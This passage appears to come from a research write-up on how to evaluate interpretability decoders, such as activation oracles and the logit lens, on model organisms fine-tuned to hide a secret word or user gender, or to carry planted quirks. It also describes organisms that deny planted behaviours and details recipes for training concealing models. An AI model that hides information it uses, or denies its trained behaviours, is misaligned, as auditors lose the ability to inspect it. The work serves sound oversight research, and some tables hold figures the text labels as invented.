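A secret-keeping organism needs two measurements, rather than the one needed for a quirk, because it should use its information without stating it. For Taboo, the first is how strongly the organism's hints depend on its word. An evaluator can collect several hundred hints, show each to a judge with a list of twenty candidate words, and count how often the judge picks the organism's word. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, and the base model's hints provide a further control. Some words are easier to hint at than others, so evaluators should match organisms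 that have the same word.

The second measurement is the disclosure rate, the share of replies that contain the word, including translations and deliberate misspellings. It should be close to zero for every organism, both during the game and when a user demands the answer. If an organism writes "gold", a decoder reading the activations of that reply can recover the word from the text.

Refusing and hinting can conflict, because extra training in refusing may make an organism's hints vaguer, and very clear hints reveal the word to anyone who reads them. The decoder test should therefore use replies that do not reveal the word. The invented figures below show how the check changes a comparison between three recipes that train the word "gold" into the same base model.

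| Organism | Hints that identify the word | Replies that disclose it | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Recipe B, first attempt | 35% | 0% | 10% |
| Recipe B, more training | 79% | 0% | 28% |
| Recipe C | 81% | 12% | 55% |

On the first attempt, recipe B appears to hide the word three times as well as recipe A. Nearly all of that advantage disappears once B's hints depend on the word as strongly as A's. Recipe C matches the others on hints, but some of its 55% may come from replies that contain the word, so the evaluator has to remove those replies before comparing C with A.

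For user gender, the first measurement would be how often the male and female versions give different, gender-appropriate answers to the same question, such as the recommended intake of iron. The second would be how often they state the user's gender outright. In its survey of earlier work, *How to train your model organism* lists no measurements of general knowledge, conversation quality or reasoning for the organisms of Cywiński and colleagues, so side effects like the gender organism's shortened answers could differ between secret-keeping organisms.

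## Fixing the decoder and the scoring procedure

Comparisons between well-matched organisms are still misleading if the decoder changes along with the organism. Reading a different token or layer, or asking a different question, can change the score of the same organism by ten points or more, and someone who sees only the two scores could easily attribute the difference to the organism. An evaluator therefore has to choose the decoder and scoring procedure first, and keep both fixed while varying the organism.

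### Which activations the oracle receives

In their headline test on secret-keeping organisms, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activations of every token in the target prompt. They also tried giving it only the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. For a narrow oracle, trained only on questions about hidden instructions, this raised accuracy on Taboo from 4.4% to 21.6%. In the headline test, the best earlier interpretability method, the logit lens, scored 4% and the fully trained oracle scored 21%. The narrow oracle therefore did about as well as the logit lens when given the full prompt, and about as well with one token as the fully trained oracle did with the full prompt. Single-token inputs work well for Taboo in general, so the fully trained oracle can probably score above 21% too.

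For gender and the side instruction, the full sequence worked better than one token. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a similar result on a task without organisms, in which an oracle has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the final token and 2.10 when it received the last fifty. The best selection of tokens therefore depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't try several selections and keep the best one, as an evaluator who knows it can. They recommend the full sequence as a default.

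The choice of layer matters in a similar way. Moving from 50% to 75% of the model's depth lowered the oracle's scores on all three secrets. On ordinary text classification, the same oracles worked about equally well at every depth from 25% to 75%, including two depths not used in training. Testing on easy tasks can therefore fail to reveal that the layer matters for secrets. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that the best single layer on its own set of tests was at 62% of the model's depth, and that supplying five neighbouring layers at once improved results further.

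The choice of layer has the largest effect on logit lens scores for quirks. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between each organism and a reference model. At each of 35 token positions, a judge picked the tokens related to the quirk from the hundred most probable. The score is the total probability of the picked tokens, averaged over the positions. The table gives the scores for the OLMo submarine organisms at the last two of the model's sixteen layers.

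| Recipe | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Mixed DPO | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Unmixed DPO | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixed transcript distillation | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Unmixed transcript distillation | 0.3% | 68.7% |

Unmixed transcript distillation has the lowest score at the second-to-last layer and the highest at the last layer, so the choice of layer determines whether this recipe appears to hide the quirk best or worst. For activation oracles on the same OLMo models, scores also often differed substantially between the two layers tested, and neither layer was consistently better.

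### How the oracle was built, and what it is asked

For each secret, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle and reported the result for the better one. They chose between them using separate validation prompts, which is good practice because a question that did well on those prompts by luck has no advantage on the test prompts. But the chosen question could still do well on the test prompts because it happens to suit these particular organisms. To guard against this, the evaluator would have to choose the wording on one set of organisms and test it on another.

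The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Models that learned facts about invented people, but were not trained to hide them, correctly answered more than 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama outscored the models whose activations they decoded. A low score on one format is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

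Differences in how the oracle was trained can also be mistaken for differences between organisms. For example, changing the learning rate moved the narrow oracle's gender score from 91% to 65%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was more sensitive to the learning rate than the oracles for the other models. Changing the rate sometimes improved that oracle's answers to yes-or-no questions but worsened its answers to open questions, or the reverse.

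The layer at which the activations enter the oracle also affects the results. On Llama 3.3 70B, inserting them after the first layer instead of the second lowered performance on all three tests, by between 1% and 11%. The largest drop was on the side instruction, where the oracle led the best earlier interpretability method by 59 to 52. A drop of 11% is about enough to remove that lead, whether it means points or a proportion of the score.

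Even with all these settings fixed, retraining the oracle with a new seed gives a slightly different decoder. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained the same oracle recipe with three seeds. Its benchmark covers eleven tasks, most of them about a model's ordinary reasoning, and adjusts the scores so that guessing scores zero. Replacing the original question-and-answer data with a new set raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. Separately, replacing web text with the model's own output raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. All the changes together raised it to 0.435.

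The charts show the individual seeds as dots, but the paper gives no number for the spread between them. It is still possible to work out how small the spread has to be for the gains to stand out. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation s, the difference between two averages of three seeds has a standard error of

s · √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

With so few seeds, a difference must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 2.3s, to be significant at the 5% level. The gain of 0.066 from the new questions is therefore significant only if s is below about 0.029, and the gain of 0.030 from the model's own text only if s is below about 0.013. The order of the recipes reportedly stayed the same across seeds, which is reassuring for the larger gain. But the benchmark averages over many tasks, so scores could vary more between seeds on a single task, such as Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues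 did not report repeated runs of the same oracle, so we don't know how much the oracle's seed affects the headline scores.

When the base model stays the same, an evaluator can avoid this problem by using one saved oracle for every organism. The result then applies only to that oracle. Testing oracles trained from two or three seeds on all the organisms would show whether the result holds beyond a single oracle.

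### Two ways to score an oracle

The headline secret-keeping scores and the quirk scores of the Lottery study both describe how often an activation oracle succeeds, but they come from very different procedures. For Taboo, Karvonen and colleagues used the direct procedure:

1. They gave the organism a prompt that demands the secret, such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"
2. They saved the organism's activations from halfway up the model, without subtracting those of a reference model.
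3. They asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?"
4. They checked whether the answer was the right word.

This procedure relies on knowing that there is a secret and that it is a word. For gender, the question to the oracle even includes an instruction to answer only "Male" or "Female".

Szablewski and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows nothing about the quirk, and their procedure is much longer:

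1. They ran the organism and a reference model on 20 context prompts unrelated to the quirk, and subtracted one set of activations from the other, token by token.
2. They gave these differences to the oracle as single tokens, as segments and as whole sequences, and used ten generic instructions to describe the information in them. This produced 50 descriptions for each prompt at each layer.
3. They combined the descriptions from five prompts, 250 in all, and gave them to a blind investigator, which had to name the quirk.
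4. They repeated this for all 20 prompts, both layers and every wording, making 240 calls in all.
5. They had two judge prompts score each of the 240 guesses. The coarse judge accepted any guess with enough signal about the right topic, while the fine-grained judge applied criteria specific to the quirk.
6. They averaged the two judges' verdicts at each layer and reported the higher of the two layers.

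The second procedure asks more of the oracle, because neither the prompt nor the question points towards the quirk. But it also gives the investigator many chances to find it. Suppose that only 2% of the oracle's descriptions mention submarines. If the descriptions were independent, the chance that a set of 250 contains at least one mention would be

1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If only 2% of the oracle's descriptions mention the quirk, an investigator who reads 250 of them and notices a single mention could name the quirk nearly every time. The same oracle would score 2% if it were asked one question and graded on its one answer. The true advantage is smaller, because real descriptions of the same prompts are far from independent and the investigator may overlook a single mention among 250. Still, the score measures the oracle and the investigator together, not the share of the oracle's descriptions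 that are correct.

The scores from the two studies are therefore not on a common scale. If a secret-keeping organism scores 21% with the direct procedure and a quirk organism scores 50% with the investigator, the quirk is not necessarily easier to read. A fair comparison would score both organisms with the same procedure, or preferably with each of the two procedures.

The choice of judge can change scores even within one study. Suppose the coarse judge accepts 60% of the guesses for an organism and the fine-grained judge accepts 20%. The combined score is 40%, but the coarse judge alone would give 60%. Szablewski and colleagues used only the coarse judge when they retrained OLMo organisms with new seeds and when they tried a different reference model, so those scores are not comparable with the ones in their main results.

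Some details of a procedure matter less. For steering, the same researchers halved the amount of text they gave the investigator and, separately, removed the unsteered text it normally gets for comparison. Neither change made much difference at the layer they tested. They steered each organism at the highest strength at which it still wrote coherent text. When they used the lowest of these strengths for a whole family, the high scores tended to fall, so in a case like this it is fairer to apply the same rule for choosing the strength than to use the same strength for every organism.

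### Measuring the noise floor

A lenient judge sometimes accepts a guess that is right by accident, so a score needs a noise floor for comparison. As their noise floor, Szablewski and colleagues report an upper bound on how often each quirk's judge accepts guesses about organisms with a different quirk. They exclude pairings of baking with Italian food because the two families share context prompts.

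At the earlier of the two layers in OLMo, the bound was 6.4% for the submarine judge on Italian-food organisms, 3.6% for the same judge on baking organisms, and 2.7% for the Italian-food judge on submarine organisms. At the later layer it was 0% in every direction. Nearly all the false successes came from a single context prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. Descriptions of such a text may well mention war, which would be enough to mislead a lenient submarine judge. A submarine score of 5% could therefore be noise at the earlier layer, but would be harder to dismiss at the later one. Different context prompts could have a higher or lower floor of false successes, so an evaluator who replaces them has to measure it again.

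The floor can be so high that almost no organism clears it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to measure the share of active features related to the quirk in twelve Gemma organisms. Only one cleared its floor, with a share of 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The best Italian-food organism had a higher share, 0.070, but its floor was 0.075. These floors are uncertain because each comes from only seven control scores.

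The same experiment shows why the untouched base model should also be a control. When the prompts were about the quirk's subject and the researchers used no reference model, ordinary Gemma scored above the noise floor for both quirks, though it had neither. A prompt about military strategy or food is likely to activate some features related to submarines or Italian cooking in any model. Testing organisms with a different quirk would reveal this only if the evaluator used the same prompts.

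For Taboo, an evaluator can count how often the oracle's answers for each organism contain the words planted in the others, and should keep a separate count for each word. Suppose an oracle answers "moon" on 10% of attempts regardless of the organism, and never names any of the other nineteen words by accident. The average floor over the twenty words is only 0.5 percentage points, but the "moon" organism's score includes 10 points that have nothing to do with its activations. For gender, the floor is 50% if the oracle guesses "Male" and "Female" equally often. An oracle that usually answers "Male" would score well on every male organism and badly on every female one.

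### Why the best layer inflates the score

Reporting the higher of two layers adds an upward bias, because the higher measurement is more likely to be the one that chance has raised. Suppose both layers have the same true score μ, and each measured score, X₁ and X₂, has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The larger of the two measurements equals

(X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2

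The first part averages to μ. The second is positive unless the two measurements are equal, and its average is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If σ is 5 points, an organism with a true score of 30% at both layers will get 32.8% on average. If σ is 10 points, it will get 35.6%. The researchers used three layers for steering and the logit lens, which makes the bias about 0.85σ.

The bias shrinks if the errors at the two layers tend to go in the same direction, as they may when both layers use the same context prompts. It also shrinks if one layer is much better than the other, since the better layer then nearly always scores higher. The bias raises scores most for organisms with noisier measurements or two layers that perform similarly, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. The confidence intervals that Szablewski and colleagues report for their oracle scores do not account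 for the layer selection, as they acknowledge, or for the dependence between repeated judgements.

Selecting the best layer also assumes knowledge that an auditor lacks. If an oracle scores 60% at one layer and 10% at the other, the researcher can accurately report 60% for the better layer, but an auditor who does not know the quirk cannot tell which layer is giving the right answers. The best layer may also differ between organisms, so comparing their best scores may mean comparing two different decoders.

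The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using a few practice organisms and keep it for all the others. Reporting both layers separately also works. An evaluator with no practice organisms can choose the layer with half of the context prompts and measure the score with the other half. This removes most of the bias from chance but still requires knowing the quirk. The noise floor should be calculated the same way as the score, so if the score is the higher of two layers, the control scores should be too.

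### Decoding with and without a reference model

The main quirk results use diffing, but the headline secret-keeping results do not. To see how much this can matter, suppose the activations have two dimensions and the second carries only the quirk. The text being processed contributes (20, 0), an ordinary round of chat training contributes (3, 0), and the quirk contributes (0, 1). An oracle receives only the direction of a vector, so only the quirk's share of the vector's length matters.

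| What the oracle receives | Vector | Quirk component after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The organism's own activation | (23, 1) | 0.04 |
| Difference from the model before chat training | (3, 1) | 0.32 |
| Difference from the model just before quirk training | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

In this example, subtracting an early reference model increases the quirk's share about sevenfold, and subtracting a perfect one leaves only the quirk. Real activations don't separate this cleanly, because the quirk's effect also depends on the text.

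The measured effect is far larger with the logit lens. The submarine organism that scores 68.7% at the last layer in the table above scores about 0.001% when the researchers apply the lens to its own activations without a reference. None of the other four submarine organisms scores higher than that without diffing. The logit lens normally shows which token the model is about to write, and an organism is unlikely to write about submarines on ordinary prompts.

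For oracles, diffing also gave better scores overall where the scores were above the noise floor, but it changed how scores varied between recipes too. Among the OLMo Italian-food organisms, scores differed greatly between recipes with diffing but were roughly constant without it. So for these organisms, the apparent effect of the recipe depends on whether the auditor has a reference model. Someone who plans to audit a model without a reference should test the decoder without one.

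An evaluator who uses diffing has to decide which model to subtract. Szablewski and colleagues normally subtracted the nearest common ancestor of all the organisms, which for OLMo is the model before its ordinary DPO training. The difference for a typical OLMo organism therefore includes the effects of all that training as well as the quirk, as in the middle row of the example. The integrated organisms acquire the quirk during the ordinary DPO, so there is no version of them with the ordinary training but without the quirk.

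The alternative reference was a sibling model that went through the same ordinary DPO, with the data in a different order and without the quirk. Oracle and steering scores were often, but not always, similar with either reference, while logit-lens scores differed widely. A change of reference can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the recipe, especially with the logit lens, so all the organisms in a comparison should share the same reference.

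### Training the oracle on the organism

All the oracles described here were trained on activations from ordinary models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests training an oracle on activations from fine-tuned models to improve diffing. This might help if activations from organisms differ too much from those the current oracles were trained on.

If the evaluator trains a new oracle on each organism, a gap in scores could come from either the organisms or the oracles. Suppose organism A scores 40% with oracle A, and organism B scores 20% with oracle B. Running each oracle on both organisms helps to separate the two explanations. If oracle A also scores 40% on organism B, oracle B is probably the weaker decoder. If both oracles score about 20% on organism B, organism B is probably harder to read. The evaluator should also train each oracle with more than one seed, since a single poor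 training run could produce the same gap.

The training questions must not reveal the secret either. An oracle trained on "gold" as the answer to questions about this organism could repeat it without using the activations. Training on one group of organisms and testing on others with different secrets avoids this, and also allows the same oracle to be used throughout the comparison.

### Calibration and confident errors

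A well-calibrated oracle would be right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and they note that it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. This affects how an auditor should interpret an answer and can distort comparisons between organisms.

The clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles were close to chance at detecting it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes much of this result to the Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "No" whatever the question. On a version of the task that used activations from the model's written reasoning, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the probability it assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" was usually higher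 in the sycophantic cases.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score here is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, where a logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting it into a probability. The oracle's AUC was 0.83. The invented figures below show how this can happen and how it could be mistaken for a difference between organisms.

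| | Two positive cases | Two negative cases | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism 1 | −1, −2 | −4, −5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Organism 2 | 2, 1 | −1, −2 | 100% | 1.0 |

The oracle answers "Yes" only when the score is above zero. For organism 1, it always answers "No" and gets half the cases right. For organism 2, every score is three points higher and every answer is right. Accuracy doubles, although the scores separate the cases equally well in both organisms. An evaluator who compares organisms with yes-or-no questions should therefore report both accuracy and how well the scores separate the cases.

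However, using AUC does not fully resolve the critique. Computing it requires cases with known labels, which an auditor with a single suspect model may not have. An AUC of 0.83 shows that the oracle's output contains useful information about sycophancy, but someone who reads only its answers would still see "No" nearly every time.

For open questions, the evaluator can sample several answers per item and keep only the items on which most answers agree. On Taboo, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that 46.6% of answers were correct with a single-token input. (This is more than double the headline 21% on a task with the same name, which is another reason to check the set-up before comparing scores.) Requiring at least 80% agreement among ten answers per item left only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those were correct. With this filter, the oracle answered about 18% of all items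 correctly and effectively abstained on four out of five.

That may be a good trade for an auditor, who can act on a reliable answer and look further when there is none. But an oracle can be consistent and wrong. If it returns "moon" nine times out of ten for an organism whose word is "gold", the wrong answer passes the filter. The 94.3% is an average over the test items, and precision could be much lower on a particular organism. To find out, an evaluator would have to set the threshold on some organisms and measure precision on others. The forty secret-word organisms built for *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* would suit this test well, since they cover two base models.

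### Settings to freeze before changing the organism

The evaluator should write down the following settings before scoring the first test organism. If a setting changes later, the evaluator needs to rescore the earlier organisms. Some settings cannot keep the same value across base models, so the evaluator should fix a rule for them in advance, such as reading the layer closest to half of the model's depth.

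- **Oracle:** the exact saved weights, or the full training procedure and the number of seeds if each base model needs a new oracle. The numerical precision belongs here too, since Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B at reduced precision.
- **Injection:** the layer at which activations enter the oracle, the formula and the strength. Doubling the strength raised one score for avoiding false statements from 79% to 85% in the work on better oracles.
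- **Prompts to the organism:** their exact text, the system prompt and chat format, and the settings for sampling any replies.
- **Activations:** the layers and token positions, including whether they come from the prompt, the reply or both.
- **Reference model:** which model to subtract, or a decision to use none.
- **Questions to the oracle:** the wording, the number of answers per question, the sampling temperature and any rule for combining the answers.
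- **Investigator:** the model version, its instructions, and how many descriptions it receives at a time.
- **Scoring:** the judge's model version and criteria, the way to combine several judges, and the spellings or synonyms that count as correct. For yes-or-no questions, also the threshold for a "Yes".
- **Selection:** how to choose between layers, wordings or token positions, and which practice organisms to use for the choice.
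- **Controls:** the base model and the organisms with other secrets or quirks that supply the noise floor, scored in the same way as the test organisms.
- **Exclusions:** the rules for removing replies that disclose the secret and organisms that fail the checks on behaviour or coherence.

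## Repeating the same fine-tuning run

Once the organisms match and the decoder is fixed, the simplest replication is to run the same recipe on the same base model with a new random seed. If the score changes a lot, a result from one organism doesn't reliably predict the result from the next, even with the same method. Szablewski and colleagues ran this test on organisms with quirks and found that the score changed little. There seems to be no equivalent test for organisms with secrets.

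### What a seed controls

In fine-tuning, the seed can affect four things:

- The order of the training examples. The model learns from small batches, and each batch changes the model that the next batch trains.
- The adapter's starting values. In LoRA's product BA, B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so the adapter has no effect at first. In the first update only B changes, and it can respond to activations only along the few random directions in A. Two runs therefore start learning along different directions.
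- Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside the model or adapter to zero at each training step, so that the model doesn't depend too much on any of them.
- The sample of training data. Researchers draw the unrelated chat for a Taboo organism from a larger collection, and a language model writes the hints. A fresh draw from the same sources follows the same recipe but produces different examples.

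Many training programs set several of these sources of randomness from a single seed. To change one at a time, the researcher can save the chosen examples in a file, save the adapter's starting values and load them in every run, and give the shuffling and the dropout their own random number generators. Nine runs, combining three starting adapters with three data orders, would show which of the two matters more. Repeating one run with nothing changed would also be useful, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training.

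Someone who only wants to know whether a published score replicates can change all four at once, since this is closest to what happens when another group follows the same recipe.

### Three runs of each baking recipe

Szablewski and colleagues trained all seven baking recipes on OLMo with three data orders each, making 21 organisms. They scored every organism with the activation oracle, the logit lens and steering. Scores varied little within nearly every set of three, and the exceptions still varied much less than scores did between recipes. The researchers take this as evidence that the differences between recipes are not just training noise.

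The result covers recipes with very different amounts of training. Training on unmixed synthetic documents, the shortest recipe, took 60 updates, while integrated DPO took nearly 3,000. However, the charts plot each run's decoder scores as dots without giving the numbers, so readers can't calculate the spread.

### How far the result carries

The main weakness, which Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge, is that decoders generally did poorly on the baking quirk. This was clearest with the logit lens. At the best of three layers, it gave baking-related tokens a total probability of only 0.01% to 0.2% for the five organisms trained with DPO or transcript distillation in the main comparison, and 2.1% and 2.4% for the two trained on synthetic documents.

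Scores this low have little room to vary. If three runs average 0.2%, none can be above 0.6%, whereas three runs that average 40% could score 0%, 20% and 100%. The baking organisms could therefore look stable under the logit lens even if retraining had a large effect on organisms that are easier to decode.

This also limits the comparison with recipes. The logit lens scores of the submarine organisms range from 3.4% to 68.7% depending on the recipe, but nobody has published reruns of those organisms with new data orders. A small spread between baking runs doesn't show how much of that gap would remain after retraining. Testing this would take little computing for the four short submarine recipes. Each run takes about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so two more runs of each recipe would take about four hours, plus scoring time. Integrated DPO needs more computing, at about four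 hours on four H100s per run.

The reruns also changed only the data order. Szablewski and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead of training an adapter, so there were no adapter starting values to vary. Most secret-keeping organisms use adapters, and the effect of varying their starting values remains untested.

The oracle scores for the reruns also come from the lenient coarse judge alone. Suppose the investigator identifies the false oven temperature in one run and only a vague interest in baking in another. The coarse judge could accept both guesses and give the two runs the same score, even though the first revealed much more. A judge that scored each false fact separately might find more variation.

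Finally, these organisms had quirks rather than secrets. The baking conversations state the false facts outright, whereas a Taboo organism has to infer its word from hints and learn to withhold it. Either step could work better in some runs than in others, which would make Taboo scores less stable, but this is a guess.

### Sampling error in the quirk rates

Szablewski and colleagues report how often each of the 21 organisms showed the quirk. These quirk expression rates are not decoding scores, but they help illustrate how to tell a real difference between runs from measurement noise. The last column gives the variance within each set of three.

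| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 3.6 |
| Mixed DPO | 29.7% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 12.9 |
| Unmixed DPO | 28.5% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 1.4 |
| Mixed transcript distillation | 29.0% | 29.2% | 27.8% | 0.6 |
| Unmixed transcript distillation | 30.6% | 28.3% | 32.2% | 3.8 |
| Mixed synthetic documents | 24.4% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 1.6 |
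| Unmixed synthetic documents | 23.4% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 6.9 |

Mixed DPO looks unstable. Its three runs average 25.6% and differ from that average by 4.1, −1.5 and −2.6 points, so the highest and lowest are nearly seven points apart. Their sample variance is 12.9, while the average of the seven variances is 4.4.

Some of this variance would appear even if every run of a recipe had the same true rate, because each measurement uses only 435 answers. At a true rate of 28%, close to the average, the sampling variance is 0.28 × 0.72 / 435 = 0.00046, or 4.6 squared percentage points. Squaring the published standard errors, which are rounded, gives 4.7. The observed 4.4 is slightly lower, so on this calculation sampling alone could explain all the variation between runs.

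The mixed DPO runs are not strong evidence against this. With sampling error alone, any one recipe would have about a 5% chance of a variance as high as 12.9 relative to its expected value, but the chance that at least one of the seven recipes would vary this much is about 31%.

However, the calculation doesn't rule out an effect of retraining. With three runs for each of seven recipes, and assuming the total variance is the same for every recipe, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 to 10.9. Subtracting 4.6 from the upper end leaves 6.3, so the true rates of different runs could vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

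The reruns also show that two recipes can seem matched in one run but differ on average. In the first run, integrated DPO and mixed DPO are close, at 30.6% and 29.7%. Over three runs, they average 31.4% and 25.6%. The gap of 5.8 points has a standard error of about 1.8 from sampling, so it is probably real. An evaluator who wants to match recipes, rather than two particular organisms, should therefore compare averages over several runs.

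### Why shared prompts call for a paired analysis

The calculation above treats the answers from different runs as independent, but all the organisms answered the same 435 prompts. Some prompts probably bring out the quirk more easily than others, which raises or lowers the rates of all the runs together without creating differences between them. The 4.6 squared points may therefore overstate how much the runs should differ by chance.

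The expected variance between identical runs depends on how the 28% is spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 28% chance of bringing out the quirk, the expected variance would be 4.6. If 28% of the prompts always brought it out and the rest never did, identical runs would get identical scores, so the expected variance would be zero and the observed 4.4 would be entirely due to retraining. The true expected variance is somewhere between zero and 4.6, but it can't be worked out from the published totals.

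A paired analysis compares two runs prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts on which only one run shows the quirk, and c the number on which only the other run does. The difference between their rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The quirk appeared in 129 of the 435 answers in the first run of mixed DPO and 100 of the 435 in the third, so b − c is 29. The invented values of b and c below show two ways to get this difference.

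| | Quirk in run 1 only | Quirk in run 3 only | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runs mostly agree | 34 | 5 | 6.7 points | 1.4 points |
| The runs often disagree | 94 | 65 | 6.7 points | 2.9 points |

The difference is nearly five standard errors, and almost certainly real, if the runs mostly agree, but only 2.3 standard errors if they often disagree. Because this is the largest gap in a table of 21 runs, 2.3 standard errors is weak evidence. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 3.0, close to the standard error for runs that often disagree.

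Szablewski and colleagues released their organisms, so someone could generate new answers and run the paired analysis. Generating several answers per prompt would be better, because it would show how often each organism's answers to the same prompt differ. The same approach works for decoders if researchers score every run on the same prompts and keep the result for each prompt, not just the average.

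### What seeds change in other models

The largest relevant study of repeated training, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), covers training from scratch rather than fine-tuning. It compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used the same data and settings but different starting weights and a different data order. Because both changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

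At each size, the runs generally reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two of the tests, runs of the same size ended training with a kappa of about 0.5. If there are four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs with similar accuracy choose the same answer only 62.5% of the time. Similarly, a decoder could get the same average score on two Taboo organisms while succeeding on quite different prompts for each.

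Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size. Their training loss, which normally falls fairly smoothly, had sudden spikes. If 4% of fine-tuning runs failed in a similar way, a set of three runs would have only about a 12% chance of including a failure. A few consistent reruns suggest that typical variation is small, but they can easily miss rare failures. The 4% is not a reliable estimate for organisms, because fine-tuning is much shorter than these runs and starts from a finished model.

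The measures of gender bias varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. An unreliable judge could make organisms look unstable in the same way.

Van der Wal and colleagues cite fine-tuning studies from 2020 and 2021 by Dodge, McCoy, Mosbach and others, which showed that small changes in random factors can substantially change the results. The stable baking scores may therefore not be typical.

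*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) is a good example of how to report results from repeated runs. It fine-tuned GPT-2 to strengthen or weaken a grammatical preference, using five seeds for each version of the training data. The effect of the strengthening data averaged 0.73 on the study's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 and a range of 0.66 to 0.84. The full table also shows that the seeds with the largest strengthening effects had the largest weakening effects, a pattern that an average and standard deviation for each version would have hidden.

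### Secret-keeping organisms with more than one run

No published study appears to have retrained a secret-keeping organism with several seeds and compared the decoding scores. Several groups have trained many Taboo organisms, but these models differ in more than the seed.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested 21 Taboo organisms, each with a different secret word. Its decoder groups activations into regions and lists the tokens associated with each region. A fixed rule for choosing the region and token found the secret word in 13 of the 21 organisms. Because each word had only one organism, the failures can't be attributed to differences between training runs.

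*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closer, with four Qwen3-8B organisms for each of five words. However, the four recipes differ in whether the organism helpfully gives hints or strictly refuses, and in whether half or all of the training data concerns the game. All 20 organisms used the same seed, 42.

Repeated runs also matter for simpler tools. The same study trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify an organism's word from its activations, and the probes were almost always right. But the test examples came from the same organisms as the training examples, so, as the study acknowledges, a probe could have learned to recognise traces of a particular fine-tuning run rather than the word itself. Training the probe on two "moon" organisms and testing it on a third, then doing the same for the other words, would help separate the two explanations.

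### Retraining a Taboo organism

The published settings of Cywiński and colleagues are detailed enough for others to train similar organisms. A minimal replication could go as follows:

1. Choose one word, such as "gold", and save the training data in a file: the hint conversations, the refusals and the unrelated chat, in the original proportions.
2. Train an adapter for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with rank 16, a scaling value (LoRA alpha) of 32, three passes through the data, batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.001. Cywiński and colleagues used a single H100 for this.
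3. Repeat the training with new seeds for the data order, the adapter's starting values and any dropout. Keep the data file and all the other settings the same. The number of runs depends on how precise the estimate needs to be.
4. Check that each organism learned its word. Cywiński and colleagues collected 1,000 hints and had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each one pointed to the word. Also check how often the organism discloses the word.
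5. Decide in advance what counts as a failed run, such as an organism whose hints are no better than the base model's. Report how many runs failed, and never drop one because its secret is hard to decode.
6. Score all the organisms with the same saved oracle, prompts and judge.
7. Publish every run's decoding score, hint score and disclosure rate, along with the results for each prompt.

If every run reuses the same data file, the result applies only to those conversations. To include variation from the data, the researcher can have the same language model write new hints for some runs and draw new chat examples from the same collection. The earlier Taboo organisms cannot replace these reruns, even for a word that appears in both sets, because Cywiński and colleagues trained them with rank 8 and ten passes through the data, so any difference in score could come from the recipe.

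## Changing the training recipe

Changing the training recipe can change the decoders' scores a great deal, even when the organisms show the quirk about equally often. Rerunning the same recipe barely changed the scores on the baking quirk. Most of the evidence comes from the small quirk organisms of Szablewski and colleagues. The closest evidence on concealment comes from AuditBench, whose larger organisms deny their planted behaviours, but some of its recipes train the behaviour in more strongly than others.

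### The training objective

With diffing, the activation oracle and its investigator named the quirk 41.1% of the time on average for directly trained organisms. The six made with integrated DPO averaged 10.8%. If the 41.1% average weights all 38 organisms in the main comparison equally, the other 32 averaged about 47%, more than four times the rate for the six.

Integrated DPO came last or second to last for every quirk, with both the oracle and steering. The other recipes had no stable order, which is clearest in the logit lens scores below. Each score is the total probability of quirk-related tokens at the best of three layers in OLMo.

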